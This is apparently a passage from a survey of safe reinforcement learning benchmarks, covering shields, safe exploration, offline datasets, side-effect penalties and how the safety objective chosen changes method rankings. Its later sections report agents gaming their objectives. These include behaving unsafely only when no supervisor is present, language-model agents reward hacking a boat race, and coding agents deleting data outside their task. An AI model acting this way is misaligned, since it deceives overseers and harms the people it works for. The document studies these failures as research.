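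4. The shield looks for a replacement. Braking would leave the robot 0.525 m away at 0.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 0.125 m, so ψ returns braking.
5. The robot brakes, and the environment returns a new state and a reward.
6. The learning algorithm stores the result and updates the policy, and the loop starts again.

Every verified action leads to a state with at least one verified action, so if the robot starts in such a state, it stays safe for the whole episode. The safety layer described earlier checks only one step ahead and does not guarantee this.

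When several actions are safe, ψ can choose one at random or use a fixed backup controller. Other shields use *action projection*, which replaces the proposed action with the closest safe one, as filters based on barrier functions do. A third kind uses *action masking*, which removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.6 m/s², it needs 0.83 m to stop from 1 m/s, and a shield designed for a stopping distance of 0.5 m will let it hit the vase. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers every disturbance the real system can experience. Building the set of safe states also takes a lot of computation. One standard technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible with more than about four state variables.

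In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) present a shield that does not need exact dynamics. It takes a set of possible transition probabilities and guarantees a minimum probability of safety under the worst of them. They prove that it allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. The set can come from sampled data, but any accidents while collecting the samples should count as training violations.

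### Three kinds of shield on a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared three types of shield (replacement, projection and masking) on an inverted pendulum and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hover in place. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each, and gave all the shields the same set of safe states. None of the shielded agents violated the constraints during training, while the unshielded agents violated them even after their performance had levelled off.

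The results below are for trained policies on the drone, with the shield still active. Rewards closer to zero are better. The learning algorithm can credit the reward either to the action the policy proposed or to the action the drone executed, and it can also subtract a penalty whenever the shield intervenes.

| Learner | Shield | Action credited | Reward | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
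| SAC | projection | proposed | −0.20 | 52% |
| SAC | random replacement | proposed | −0.15 | 5% |
| PPO, discrete actions | random replacement | carried out | −0.42 | 82% |
| PPO, discrete actions | random replacement | proposed | −0.13 | 2% |
| PPO, discrete actions | random replacement | proposed, with penalty | −0.11 | under 1% |

All five combinations had no violations, so a benchmark that counted only violations would rate them equal. But the policy in the third row proposed an action that the shield couldn't verify in 82% of steps. Some of those actions may have been harmless, since a shield can reject safe actions, but the drone shouldn't fly with that policy unless the shield is on. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the poor result to training PPO on the shield's replacement actions, because PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current policy.

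Replacement gave a higher average reward over the five algorithms than projection or masking, but the order varied by algorithm. On the trained drone policies, masking had the highest reward of any shield with TD3 (−0.16) and the lowest with DQN (−0.15, compared with −0.05 to −0.09 for the others).

The shielded agents converged about as fast as the unshielded ones or faster, possibly because they had fewer actions to try. TD3 without a shield ended with a reward of −0.90. However, these results come from two small stabilisation tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues say that more complex benchmarks are needed to establish which kind of shield is best.

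### Control methods against reinforcement learning

In Krasowski and colleagues' study, every shield had the same model, whereas Yuan and colleagues use safe-control-gym to compare methods that start with very different information. The suite includes a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. The suite can randomise the starting state, masses and lengths, add noise or sudden jolts to the actions and sensor readings, and apply outside forces such as wind.

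The study compared PPO and SAC, which had no model, with GP-MPC, a control method that plans ahead using equations of motion and corrects them from data. To make the task harder for GP-MPC, its model was given parameters overestimated by 150%. Even so, PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's untrained performance. GP-MPC reached its own best performance with about a tenth of their data or less.

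Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of time that the cart-pole spent violating its constraints after different amounts of training. GP-MPC and a learned barrier function needed far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations. Once trained, all three did about equally well, so a comparison of final policies would not have shown this difference. Ordinary PPO improved with training but never did as well as GP-MPC or the barrier function.

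When Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole, GP-MPC and a simpler model-based controller seemed less affected than the learned policies, but the two controllers were no more robust than PPO to noise on the motor commands.

### Can the comparison be fair?

Yuan and colleagues say that GP-MPC needs less data than PPO largely because it starts with a reasonable model. An engineer who has the equations of motion can therefore use the comparison to see how much they reduce the data needed. Because PPO never had the equations, the comparison doesn't show that GP-MPC has the better learning algorithm.

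Ranking the two kinds of method together by training violations would be unfair. A method with a correct model and a verified shield has zero violations by construction, so its score confirms that the model is correct but reveals little about the learner. Krasowski and colleagues add a practical difficulty: the safety function must be in a form that different shields can all use efficiently, and what counts as safe varies between applications.

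There are at least three better options. A benchmark can give every method the same information, as Krasowski and colleagues did. It can compare only methods that start without a model, as *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* does in safe-control-gym, testing them on constraints, robustness and transfer. It can also make the information a setting that researchers vary, for instance by testing each method with a model that is accurate, 50% off and 150% off. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) recommends environments that expose the available prior knowledge, partly so that researchers can fairly compare how much data each method needs.

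Safety violations that occur while collecting data before policy training should also count. In safe-control-gym, the safety layer trains its constraint models before PPO training begins. If a real robot had collided with obstacles while collecting that data, counting violations only from the start of PPO training would miss those collisions.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Counting violations treats each one as a separate event, but some mistakes end learning altogether. A Markov decision process is *ergodic* if, under every fixed policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that such an environment is arguably easier to learn because it is "explorative by itself", meaning that the agent eventually reaches every state whatever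 it does.

Many exploration methods depend on the agent being able to recover from wherever it goes, because they send it to places it has rarely visited. Such a method could send a delivery robot down a flight of stairs. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Even occasional random actions can cause an accident. A robot that passes the stairs 100 times, with a 1% chance of stepping off each time, has about a 63% chance of falling at least once.

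The 2012 paper defines safety through ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent must always be able to get back. Finding the best exploration policy under this condition is NP-hard, so the paper uses a faster method that is guaranteed safe but may miss the best policy. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, this method explored better than classical ones. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* applies the same idea to single states: the agent may visit a state only if it can reach it from the safe set and return along a safe path.

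A shield alone doesn't solve this problem. A robot that backs into a narrow dead end may be able to stay there forever without touching anything, but it won't deliver any more parcels.

Rewards can also be called ergodic, meaning that one long run has the same average as many separate runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that an ergodic Markov chain is sufficient for this but not necessary. The two averages differ if, for example, one robot in ten falls down the stairs and earns nothing from then on, while the average over all ten stays fairly high.

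Ordinary benchmarks hide irreversible mistakes because they reset the environment after every episode. A simulated robot that falls at step 10 loses the remaining 990 steps and then reappears at its starting position, whereas someone would have to carry a real robot back. An environment that tests safe exploration should therefore contain states from which the agent cannot recover, and either withhold resets or report how many each method used.

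### Learning from logged data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and takes no actions until training is over. Every offline method therefore has zero training violations, so this measure is no use for ranking them. Any harm occurs earlier, when someone collects the data, or later, when the policy first acts.

In offline learning, the dataset is also part of the benchmark. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents DSRL, a collection of over 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from the similar BulletSafetyGym, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary safe reinforcement learning agents with a range of cost budgets, then removed near-duplicates so that the episodes covered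 many combinations of reward and cost. The agents could behave unsafely while generating this data because they were trained in simulation.

Other researchers can apply filters that make the data harder to learn from. One filter thins out the data, and another removes episodes in a chosen range, such as those with high reward and low cost. A third imitates corrupted logs by relabeling some dangerous episodes as safe and raising their recorded rewards.

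The table shows average reward and cost for four of the seven methods on 23 representative tasks. A cost of 1 equals the budget.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| CDT | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 |
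| CPQ | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 |

BC-All imitates every recorded episode, and BC-Safe is identical except that it imitates only episodes within budget. BC-All's average cost is well over budget in all three suites, while BC-Safe's is within budget in two. CDT predicts actions from a sequence of past states, along with a desired reward and cost. CPQ estimates the future reward and cost of each action.

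Liu and colleagues describe CDT as the more balanced method, and it earns more reward than BC-Safe in most tasks. But by a count from their published figures, BC-Safe stayed within budget in 19 of the 23 tasks and CDT in only 13, so the simpler approach of copying safe behaviour was safe more often. Copying works only if the log contains enough safe behaviour, and even then it can fail. On one of the MetaDrive tasks, BC-Safe's cost was 3.25 times the budget, even though it had learned only from safe episodes.

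CPQ's cost ranged from a twentieth of the budget in MetaDrive, where it earned no reward, to 12.5 times the budget in a task where a car presses buttons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating cost. Underestimating cost makes the policy unsafe, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious to be useful, and an offline agent can't try actions to find out which error it has made.

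Averaging can hide failures, as in CRAX. Liu and colleagues averaged each method's results over three budgets, so a method can pass overall while exceeding one of them.

Most methods were safer when trained on more data, though CDT also did well with little. Corrupted episodes made some methods perform much worse, including CPQ in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A DSRL ranking therefore depends on the dataset used, and it may not hold for a company with sparse or faulty records.

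Researchers have continued to use the suite. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a new method on the same 38 tasks. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) copies most of its baseline results from Liu and colleagues instead of retraining the methods. This is possible because the data is fixed, and it saves a lot of computing. But if the original researchers tuned a baseline badly, every later method is compared with the same weak baseline.

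## Harms the agent is given no cost for

A cost can only cover harms that the designer thought of. If the delivery robot has a cost only for touching vases, it can pull a lamp off a table by its cord and still finish the episode with a cost of zero. Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* argues that listing everything a household robot should not do is nearly impossible, and that even specifying what it should do is hard.

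The safety objective here is to avoid *side effects*, which are changes that the task does not require and the agent is not explicitly penalised for. To test this, the evaluator has to measure the harm without giving the agent the measurement. Safety Gym and CRAX do give the agent this measurement; Tomilin and colleagues provide a cost signal in every task. AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym mostly test different abilities, although Gu and colleagues list both as benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

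### Reward and hidden performance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine environments on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. The agent moves one cell at a time. In most environments, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step.

Each environment has two scoring functions. The agent learns from the reward, R, while the evaluator uses a *performance function*, R*, that the agent never observes. R* measures task performance as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely.

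Leike and colleagues call an environment a *robustness problem* if R and R* are the same. In one such environment, the agent trains on a map with a bridge across lava and then faces a map where the bridge has moved by one cell. The agent loses reward if it walks into the lava, so a better learner has a reason to avoid it.

If R and R* differ, the environment is a *specification problem*. An agent can then maximise R perfectly and still score badly on R*, so a better learner may not score any higher on R*. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest giving specification problems higher priority in safety research.

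In one robustness problem, which resembles the constrained tasks in earlier sections, a robot that breaks in water has to cross an island and can observe its distance from the water. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither uses a constraint.

### The box and the absent supervisor

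In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The performance function R* subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall, but the agent's reward R doesn't include these penalties.

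In the absent-supervisor environment, the short path crosses a punishment tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Crossing the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present, but it always reduces R* by 30.

The scores below come from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which reuses both environments. The absent-supervisor rows are averages over episodes with and without the supervisor, calculated from Gallego's figures.

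| Environment | Policy | Reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | push it into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Box | push it to the right | 43 | 43 |
| Absent supervisor | always cross the tile | 32 | 17 |
| Absent supervisor | cross only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Absent supervisor | never cross | 41 | 41 |

In both environments, the policy with the highest reward is unsafe. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms ignored whether they could move the box back and took the short path when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to handle a misspecified reward.

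The table also shows a weakness of R*. The designers wanted an agent that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. But R* measures the damage, so an agent that behaves well only under supervision scores higher than one that always crosses.

### What a side-effect penalty computes

An agent might avoid unlisted harms if it had a general reason not to disturb things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

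r − β · d(s; s′).

Here, s is the state the agent has just reached, s′ is a comparison state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette.

There are three obvious choices for s′:

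- **The starting state.** In a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, although its task is only to walk to a goal.
- **The inaction state**, which is what the world would be like by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Here the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction state, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.
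- **The stepwise inaction state**, which is what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent leaves the sushi alone and keeps the vase safe.

Suppose a rescued vase counts as a deviation of 0.2, β is 10, and 15 steps remain. With the inaction state, the agent loses 2 points per step, or 30 in total, unless it lets the vase break. With the stepwise state, it loses 2 points once for the rescue, and would lose more if it put the vase back.

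The choice of d matters too. A simple option is to measure how hard it is to get back to s′. This fails in the box environment with all three comparison states. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the other side and can't restore the original position exactly, so both pushes receive the maximum penalty. *Relative reachability* instead averages, over all possible states, how much harder each one is to reach from s than from s′. Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so it receives a higher penalty.

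Relative reachability with the stepwise state gave near-optimal behaviour in all three environments. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on the hidden performance function in each environment, so some information about the harm reached the agent through tuning. They also used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction. Inaction can also be harmful. If a car would crash whenever the agent did nothing, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would spill it anyway.

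### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wanted a larger and less predictable test. Their environment runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that update together at every step:

- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
- Every other cell stays as it is.

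Small disturbances can spread or vanish. A 2 × 2 block of living cells is stable, because each cell has three living neighbours. If the agent removes one cell, the block repairs itself. If it removes two, the other two die. The agent freezes the cells around it, so these changes happen only after it moves away.

The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a blue area, 1 for each red cell it removes, and 1 for leaving through the exit. Green patterns have no effect on its reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

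To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley copy the starting state and let it run without the agent for as long as the episode lasted. They then run this copy and the world the agent acted in for another 1,000 steps, recording how often each position contains a green cell. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two resulting maps, the least total effort needed to turn one into the other. Shifting a green cell by one square adds about 0.2, shifting it by ten adds 0.96, and destroying it adds 1. Because the maps are averaged over 1,000 steps, a disturbed pattern adds little to the score if it soon grows back.

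Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO, with and without a penalty λ for every cell that differs from the starting state. They tested the agents on 100 new levels per task, running each level ten times. The table shows results for removing red cells, with damage given as a share of the maximum possible.

| Levels | λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
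| No spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduces damage but also lowers performance modestly. With spawners, it leads the agent to destroy yellow cells that were not there at the start, the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. The last agent has almost no side effects because it does almost nothing.

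Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It compares the agent's chosen action with doing nothing, and penalises any change in how well the agent could then pursue an unrelated goal:

R(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|.

Q is the value of an action for the unrelated goal. A neural network generated that goal from random exploration, and nobody told the agent about green cells. On levels with spawners, the agent's side effects were 39% of ordinary PPO's, and it earned 11% more reward. On three tasks without spawners, its side effects were 28%, 63% and about 75% of PPO's.

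A penalty for changing the starting state did better than this on side effects in two of those three tasks, but with spawners the penalized agent usually earned no reward. Levels that stay still unless the agent acts can therefore make a crude penalty look good. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, so the results may be weaker on new ones.

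### Is a hidden harm only a missing cost?

An obvious objection to these environments is that the harm is hidden only because the designer withheld the penalty from the agent, so it seems odd to treat it as a separate safety objective. The designer of the box environment could output the 10-point penalty as a cost and set the budget to zero. Any constrained method that met the budget would then push the box to the right.

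This is correct for any one harm. But once the agent is given the cost, the environment tests whether it can satisfy a constraint, and a good score is no evidence that it would avoid damaging the lamp without that cost.

Gallego's experiment makes this change in the box environment. A language model plans its moves, receives the result, and rewrites its instructions between rounds. With reward as its only feedback, it pushed the box into the corner, for a reward of 45 and a performance of 35. When it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous action, it typically found the path that scores 43 on both. The warnings come from R*, and Gallego writes the problem as maximising reward with an expected number of warnings of zero, which is an expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.

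Gallego argues that the method is still useful because a reviewer can often see that an action was dangerous even when they can't write a rule to prevent it. This is a fair defence, but once a reviewer has flagged the harm, the agent is no longer avoiding an unlisted one. Leike and colleagues allow human feedback as a solution only if the agent gets no feedback on its behaviour in the evaluation environment.

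The evaluator still needs a cost to score the harm. SafeLife's safety score counts green cells, so an agent could leave every movable crate in the wrong place and still get a perfect score. An environment like this tests one specified harm that the agent is given no cost for. The result is evidence about other harms only if researchers haven't tuned the method to that one.

It therefore matters whether the agent receives the cost during training or only the evaluator uses it in testing. Wainwright and Eckersley say that their measure is for testing only, and that a training penalty must not single out cells of a particular colour. The public SafeLife benchmark described in Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* logs code and settings, partly so that others can check how much an agent learned about side effects. A designer could go further by measuring several harms,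 giving the agent costs for only some, and ranking methods on the rest.

The problem is harder when the reward contains no information about what is harmful. One Gridworlds agent has to water tomatoes, but can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Leike and colleagues admit that the agent has no obvious way to tell the bucket from an ingenious sprinkler that waters every tomato. An agent that learns only from reward can pass such a test only by luck. To pass reliably, it needs something else, such as a bias towards reversible actions or knowledge of what people want.

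### Tests with language models

Language models are trained on much text about what people want, so hidden harms are a fairer test for them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the Gridworlds to text and tested four models. In the box environment, average performance was 6.4 to 9.5 points below average reward. If the text version keeps the original penalties, the models left the box stuck in at least 64% to 95% of episodes. But the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so confusion may have caused some of the failures.

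An agent can also score as safe because it is confused. In another environment, where the agent should accept that it may be switched off, one model did well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward. In a boat race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles clockwise, while R* measures progress around the track. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Their reward reached about 22, but their performance stayed near 0 out of a possible 50 or so.

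Poor exploration, which Çağatan and Zhao blame, can't be the whole explanation. A larger model that completed laps without this training earned a reward of only 24, so even if the trained models had discovered laps, the reward would have given them little incentive to switch. In the absent-supervisor environment, the largest trained model reached a reward of about 40 and a performance of about 25. Of the three policies in the earlier table, the reward-maximising one, which crosses only when unsupervised, comes closest to these scores.

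Newer benchmarks use more realistic harms. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases in which coding agents cause unintended harm during ordinary tasks. About 58% involve files or systems outside the task, and 51% involve deleting or overwriting data. These are shares of selected cases, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. In *HarvestBench* (2026), the agent can see an animal in its way and how much fuel it would need to avoid killing the animal, but the task never mentions the harm. This tests whether the agent will use extra fuel to avoid a harm it can already see.

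*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, using hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. The agent can recognise each hazard only by combining two harmless-looking facts. The benchmark compares behaviour when the hazard is stated with behaviour when it is not, which helps distinguish an agent that can't avoid a harm from one that avoids it only when told. Çağatan and Zhao made a similar comparison in the boat race, where telling one model to complete laps raised its performance from −9 to 22. The missing instruction therefore explained much of that model's failure, but the model still earned less than half of the possible score when given the instruction.

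## Whether one benchmark can rank all methods

SafeLife scores side effects and CRAX scores average cost, so a good result on one says little about the other. An engineer choosing a method might hope for a single benchmark that ranks them all. There is a simple argument against this:

1. Methods optimise different safety objectives.
2. Two objectives can put the same policies in different orders.
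3. A single ranking has to fix one objective.
4. A single ranking therefore favours the methods built for that objective.

Safe reinforcement learning methods pursue different objectives. PPO-Lagrangian limits average cost, Sauté RL limits the total cost of every episode, and relative reachability penalises changes to the environment that nobody listed in advance. Ranking them all together requires choosing an objective, almost by definition. Averaging several safety scores doesn't avoid that choice, because the average is itself an objective, with weights that the designer chose. The choice is unnecessary only if one method comes first on every objective.

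The premises imply that the order of methods depends on the objective. To conclude that the ranking favours certain methods, we must also assume that methods do best on the objective they were built for, which is reasonable but sometimes false. In GUARD, a method that enforces limits state by state was generally less safe than TRPO-Lagrangian. A method built for a different objective can still win if it is well tuned and its competitor is not.

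### Three policies, three winners

The claim that objectives can disagree about the same policies is easy to prove with an example. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, the budget is 25, and three delivery robots have finished training:

| Policy | Cost per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 in every episode | 100 |
| B | 0 in 90% of episodes, 200 in the other 10% | 120 |
| C | 0 in every episode | 60 |

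The winner under each condition is the policy with the highest return among those that pass.

| Safety condition | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 24: passes | 20: passes | 0: passes | B |
| At most a 10% chance of any unsafe step in an episode | 100%: fails | 10%: passes | 0%: passes | B |
| Cost of at most 25 in every episode | 24: passes | 200: fails | 0: passes | A |
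| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR) of at most 25 | 24: passes | 200: fails | 0: passes | A |
| No unsafe steps at all | fails | fails | passes | C |

These conditions cannot all be ordered by strictness, so a benchmark cannot put them on one scale and report how far up each method gets. Three of them can be ordered, because a policy that stays within budget in every episode also has a CVaR within budget, and a policy with a CVaR within budget has an average within budget. The chance constraint does not fit this order. A meets the every-episode budget but fails the chance constraint, while B does the opposite, so neither condition is stricter than the other.

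A benchmark that measures safety only by average cost can't rank A above B, whatever budget or weight its designers choose. B has a higher return and a lower average cost than A, so any budget on average cost that allows A also allows B, and B ranks higher. If the score is instead the return minus w times the average cost, A scores 100 − 24w and B scores 120 − 20w, so B scores higher for every w ≥ 0.

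### The same reversal in published results

*SB-TRPO* reports both the average cost and the share of episodes with no unsafe steps for the same training runs on Safety-Gymnasium. The results below are for some of the 11 methods on two speed-limit tasks, in which simple robots hop or swim.

| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | CUP | 1,400 | 0.43 | 72% |
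| Hopper | FOCOPS | 970 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Hopper | CPO | 880 | 0 | 100% |
| Swimmer | P3O | 110 | 0.22 | 88% |
| Swimmer | SB-TRPO | 49 | 0.87 | 98% |

If we score these runs with the usual budget of 25 on average cost, CUP wins the hopping task and P3O wins the swimming task. If we instead allow at most a 10% chance of any violation, FOCOPS wins hopping and SB-TRPO wins swimming.

On the swimming task, which method is safer depends on the measure. P3O has about a quarter of SB-TRPO's average cost but six times as many episodes with a violation. Dividing the average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives a cost of about 2 per unsafe episode for P3O and about 40 for SB-TRPO, so P3O's violations are more frequent but much briefer.

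These figures are noisy. They come from five seeds, and the standard deviation of SB-TRPO's average cost on this task is 3.24, nearly four times the average. Another set of runs could easily produce a different order. But the two measures disagree regardless of which method has which pattern of violations.

The paper also shows how a new objective tends to come with a new top-ranked method. It argues that a positive budget makes sense for something like battery use but not for collisions, so it adds two scores: the share of episodes with no violation, and a "safe reward" that counts the return of any unsafe episode as zero. The paper's own method does well on these scores against ten baselines, most of them designed to limit average cost. The scores are reasonable tests of a method meant to avoid all violations, but an engineer who only needs to limit average cost would choose a different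 method from the same data.

### SafeLOOP's borrowed budget

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, had to compare methods whose objectives didn't match. Their method, SafeLOOP, plans ahead with several learned models of the environment. Before each decision it does the following:

1. It generates many candidate sequences of eight actions.
2. It predicts the reward and cost of each sequence with every model, and keeps the highest predicted cost.
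3. It discards sequences whose predicted cost is over the limit. If too few are left, it favours the sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Otherwise, it favours the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the eighth action.

In the experiments, SafeLOOP aimed for zero cost over the eight actions it planned ahead, while the baselines (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and LBPO) limited the expected cost of the whole future. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison difficult. They therefore set the baselines' cost limit to the average cost SafeLOOP settled at, which was below 10, whereas the official benchmark uses a limit of 25.

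On two Safety Gym tasks, SafeLOOP reached a higher reward than all three baselines with far less data. Setting the baselines' cost budget from SafeLOOP's result makes some sense, because it keeps average cost roughly equal when comparing rewards. But this budget was tighter than 25, and a tighter budget usually lowers reward. With a budget of 25, the baselines would probably have reached higher rewards, and SafeLOOP's lead might have been smaller.

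The comparison doesn't measure SafeLOOP's own objective either. Reward and average cost don't show how often the robot got through eight actions without a violation, or how often it met a hazard that it needed to start avoiding more than eight actions ahead. The experiment supports only the claim that SafeLOOP earned more reward on these two tasks at a similar average cost.

### Making average cost the standard

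The simplest way to get a single ranking is for everyone to agree on one objective. When Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as a standard, they complained that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to identify the most promising research. In practice, the standard has become a limit on average cost. Tomilin and colleagues say that CRAX is not tied to one safety formulation and that they evaluate average cost because it is popular.

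Popularity is a reasonable basis for choosing a safety objective, because researchers can build on each other's results only if they measure the same thing. A common objective also makes baselines easier to run. Wachi and colleagues note that the methods in widely used code libraries are mostly for two of the seven objectives in their survey, average cost and the almost-sure budget. Someone who tests a new method on average cost can therefore compare it with a dozen others without having to implement them.

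Ranking methods by average cost is also right when harm simply adds up. Ray and colleagues defend summing all the costs of a training run by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal safety risk. Much of the case for average cost as a universal standard depends on whether that is true. Over ten episodes, A has a total cost of 240 and B has 200, so B is slightly safer if equal sums mean equal risk.

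If the cost instead counts steps on which the robot overloads its motor, the ranking is badly wrong, even though the costs are the same as before. The motor can take 24 such steps and cool down before the next episode, but 200 in one episode burn it out. B destroys a motor in one episode out of ten on average, and A never does.

A designer could fix this case by changing the cost function, for example by adding a large cost when the motor burns out. This is good practice, but it works only if the designer knows how the damage builds up and makes the change before training. It also changes the task for everyone else who uses the benchmark.

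A common standard can also discourage work on other objectives. Wachi and colleagues point out that methods with almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward because their constraints are stricter. These methods are at a disadvantage when policies within an average budget are ranked by reward, and one that never does anything unsafe can come last.

### Converting one objective into another

If every objective could be rewritten as a limit on average cost, one average-cost benchmark would cover them all. Some objectives can be rewritten this way. A chance constraint, for example, becomes a limit on average cost if only the first unsafe step of each episode counts toward the cost. The average costs of A, B and C are then 1, 0.1 and 0. With a budget of 0.1, B ranks first, as it did under the original constraint.

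Other conversions are only conservative. Boole's inequality replaces the 10% chance constraint with a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of unsafe steps. A averages 24 unsafe steps and B averages 20, so both exceed the limit and C ranks first. This is harmless if the goal is to find a policy that certainly meets the chance constraint, but the benchmark ranks a policy with a return of 60 above one with a return of 120 that also meets the constraint.

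Even an exact conversion guarantees only that the same policies are admissible, and a method designed for the original form may be bad at finding them. The clearest case is a budget of zero, which forbids all violations. *SB-TRPO* retrained all ten baselines with this budget to test whether ordinary methods could meet it.

None of the ten baselines safely solved a task in which the Point robot must reach goals among many hazards. Three earned an average reward above 1, but their average costs were between 42 and 110. The other seven had lower costs, between about 9 and 36, but their rewards were roughly zero or less.

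Part of the explanation is that a Lagrangian method's multiplier can never fall when the budget is 0, because cost can't be negative. If the multiplier rises too high early in training, the agent permanently stays too cautious.

The paper demonstrates a different problem with CPO in a small example. In terms of the delivery robot, suppose a parcel lies just inside a corridor, where the robot can turn one way safely or the other way into a vase. The best policy is to enter and always turn the safe way, which has zero cost. But an untrained robot sometimes turns the wrong way, so entering the corridor raises its expected cost. While the robot is over its cost budget, CPO makes whichever change reduces cost the most and ignores reward, so it never makes the robot more likely to enter. A robot that starts out entering half the time can therefore never earn more than half of the best possible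 reward.

The baselines used default settings from a library whose usual budget is 25, so better tuning might have improved some of them. But raising the budget to 15 made them much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their reward.

### Several scores from the same environments

A benchmark can also keep common environments without producing a single ranking. If it logs the cost of every step, anyone can calculate the average cost, the share of episodes with a violation, the share over budget, CVaR and the maximum from the same runs, as in the table for A, B and C. Published averages are not enough because they don't show how the cost is spread over episodes.

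Ramanujam and colleagues take a step in this direction in SafeOR-Gym. For each environment, they first find the *Pareto-efficient* methods, which are those that no other method beats on both reward and cost. They then score these methods with

S = αR − (1 − α)C,

where R and C are the average reward and cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on reward. They calculate S for 101 values of α and name as best the method that leads over the largest part of the range.

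A single ranking would have hidden most of the variation in the main results, which cover eight methods in eight settings. In two settings, only one method was Pareto-efficient, so it ranked first at any weight α. In the other six, the best method depended on α. TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven settings but best in only three, and five methods were best in at least one.

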